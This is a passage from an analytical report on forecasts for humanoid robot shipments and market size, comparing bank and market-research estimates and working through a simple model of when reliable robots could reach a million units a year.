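| 2026 | $138 billion | 6.5 million | 890,000 |

Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) attributes the first increase mainly to unexpectedly fast AI progress and a 40 percent fall in manufacturing costs. El Cronista's *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones* links the second increase to better AI models, more funding, government support and companies' faster production plans.

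Goldman Sachs' *Humanoid Robots* gave an original best case, or "blue-sky" case, of a $154 billion market by 2035 if makers completely overcame the hurdles of product design, usefulness, technology, price and public acceptance. The bank's new base case is 90 percent of that, although those hurdles remain. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* reported that the AI models humanoids need still fell short on simple tasks and that scarce training data was the bottleneck.

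Morgan Stanley has revised its short-term forecasts even faster. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 14,000 to 28,000 in January, and to 50,000 in June. It also raised its forecast for China in 2030 from 262,000 to 446,000. These figures exclude prototypes and robots that makers use themselves.

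Morgan Stanley's long-term forecast barely changed. In May 2025, its *Humanoids* (2025) predicted about a billion humanoids in use by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. A year later, CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reported that the bank still expected a billion worldwide and about 302 million in China. The bank evidently took the higher sales as a sign only of a faster start, not of a larger eventual market. In a later report, it expected only small-scale commercial use in selected applications in 2027, according to Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*. It noted that spending on development can drive hardware orders before humanoids are widely adopted.

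The banks' repeated increases to their forecasts are not a reason to raise them again. If forecasters use all the available evidence, outsiders should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Several large increases in a row suggest that the banks were slow to take in the evidence, were surprised by events each time, or followed market sentiment, but two revisions per bank are too few to tell which.

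The banks also have business interests in the sector, since they trade its shares and can earn fees when robot companies raise money. Goldman Sachs (2024) warns that the firm may have a conflict of interest. Alongside its June forecast, Morgan Stanley recommended the parts maker Leaderdrive and raised its target price for the company's shares from 269 to 464 yuan. These interests are a reason to check the forecasts against independent counts, though they don't show that the analysts skewed their numbers.

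Counterpoint Research counted about 38,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Reaching Goldman's forecast of 75,000 for the year would take another 37,000 in the fourth quarter, more than twice the third-quarter figure. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Bank of America forecast of 90,000, which would take another 52,000. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000 for China, the most often revised, is also the most plausible for this year, because it looks within reach if fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's.

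The market-research firm Interact Analysis expects just over 700,000 shipments and about $15 billion in revenue in 2035, with the commercial turning point in 2032, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). That works out to about $21,400 per robot, almost exactly Goldman's average price for that year, but Goldman forecasts about nine times the sales. Cheaper robots therefore cannot explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the two firms disagree about how much useful work the robots will do.

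| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date or amount | Method | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rintamaki | Early 2026 | Human speed and 90% general reliability | End of 2026 | Several inputs scaled together | 2, performance |
| Tesla | By June 2026 | Public sales of Optimus | End of 2027 | Company plan | 4, deployment |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | Robots build a computer | February 2030 | Pooled judgement | 3, reliability |
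| Metaculus users | October 2025 | Reliable household robot | August 2032 | Pooled judgement | 3, reliability |
| Brooks | January 2026 | Dexterity still far below human hands | Beyond 2036 | Judgement | 2, performance |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | World shipments in 2030 | 1.2 million | Analysts' estimate | 4, deployment |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | World shipments in 2030 | 890,000 | Analysts' estimate | 4, deployment |
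| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | Chinese shipments in 2030 | 446,000 | Analysts' estimate | 4, deployment |
| JPMorgan | 2026 | US production in 2030 | 300,000–400,000 | Analysts' estimate | 4, deployment |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | World shipments in 2035 | Over 700,000 | Market research | 3, reliability |

### A robot forecast worked through the four premises

A rough model can show which assumption matters most for the date when customers buy a million general-purpose robots a year for productive work.

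The first premise is that data is the limiting input. Generalist AI had about 500,000 hours of data in April 2026. From there, the largest collection might double every year or keep growing 4.4-fold a year, the rate between the company's two reported totals.

The amount of data needed to meet the second premise, performance, is very uncertain. The Tribune's *AI robotics may need 10 million hours of interaction data* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that came from a call with one robotics engineer. Xiaomi's results suggest robots will need far more. Its largest model failed in 21 percent of attempts after about 20,000 hours of gripper data. If failures keep falling with the measured exponent of 0.30 and no floor, cutting them to 1 percent would take 21^(1/0.30), or about 25,500, times as much data, roughly 510 million hours.

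| Data needed | Date if data grows 4.4-fold a year | Date if data doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | April 2028 | July 2030 |
| 510 million hours | December 2030 | April 2036 |

The model's third premise is that robots which reach these amounts of data are reliable enough for customers, not just for tests. The model adds a year for trials at customers' sites and for building factories.

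**Premise 4 of the model, on deployment,** is that demand for robots for research and shows levels off at 200,000 a year, the output Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. Once customers have useful work for robots, output has to grow fivefold (2.3 doublings) to reach a million a year.

| Reliable capability | Output doubles every 7 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
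| April 2028 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| July 2030 | 2032 | 2033 | 2036 |
| April 2036 | 2038 | 2039 | 2041 |

Varying the date of reliable capability across its plausible range shifts the forecast deployment date by eight years, while varying the production doubling time shifts it by a little over three. The forecast is more sensitive to each year of doubling time, which delays deployment by 2.3 years, but the plausible doubling times cover a narrow range. The date of reliable capability is less certain because estimates of the data needed differ by a factor of about 50. Better evidence about reliability would therefore improve the forecast more than better evidence about how fast production can grow.

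Without the 200,000 ceiling, capability would matter even more. If makers followed Goldman's path, they would be shipping nearly a million robots a year by 2030, and the date the yardstick is met would depend almost entirely on when those robots became useful. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million robots for 2030 fits only the most favourable case in the table if all of them are to do productive work.

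In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy Lee says he would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities to sustain itself without people within ten years, but he expects it to have too few robot bodies. Ajeya Cotra leans towards thinking that robots' cognitive abilities are the bigger bottleneck. The model supports Cotra's view if the target is a million robots a year. But self-sufficient AI might need far more, and Lee's concern would then be much stronger, because going from a million robots a year to a billion takes another ten doublings.

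### Why robots could come later, and what could speed them up

Robots started with far less data than language models, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) makes the same comparison. Robots must also be more reliable before customers can leave them unsupervised, and manufacturers have to build each one.

The Goldman report on the engineer's call compares robots' handling of objects to the state of self-driving either before 2015 or around 2017–2018, and forecasts progress two to four times as fast. Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, about 11 years after the start of 2015 and nearly nine after mid-2017. At two to four times that speed, robots would reach a comparable stage between early 2029 and mid-2032. The comparison may be too favourable because, as the report notes, a robot has to control dozens of joints, while a car mainly steers, accelerates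 and brakes.

Robots at work could ease the data shortage quickly. If 10,000 robots each recorded 1,000 useful hours a year, they would collect the engineer's 10 million hours in one year. Makers already ship more robots than that, but a robot that repeats a dance routine adds little useful data. Goldman expects logistics and warehouses to be the first large market, according to El Cronista, because the spaces are controlled and the tasks are too varied for conventional automation. Such sites could provide paid work and varied data before robots are ready for homes.

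Amelia Michael suggests that a more capable general model could also bypass the data shortage. Public money could shorten the manufacturing stage. Metaculus forecasters give a 60 percent chance that some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031, although only 21 people had answered. In the model above, even a project that cut the production doubling time from 12 months to 7 would bring the date of reaching the yardstick forward by only about a year.
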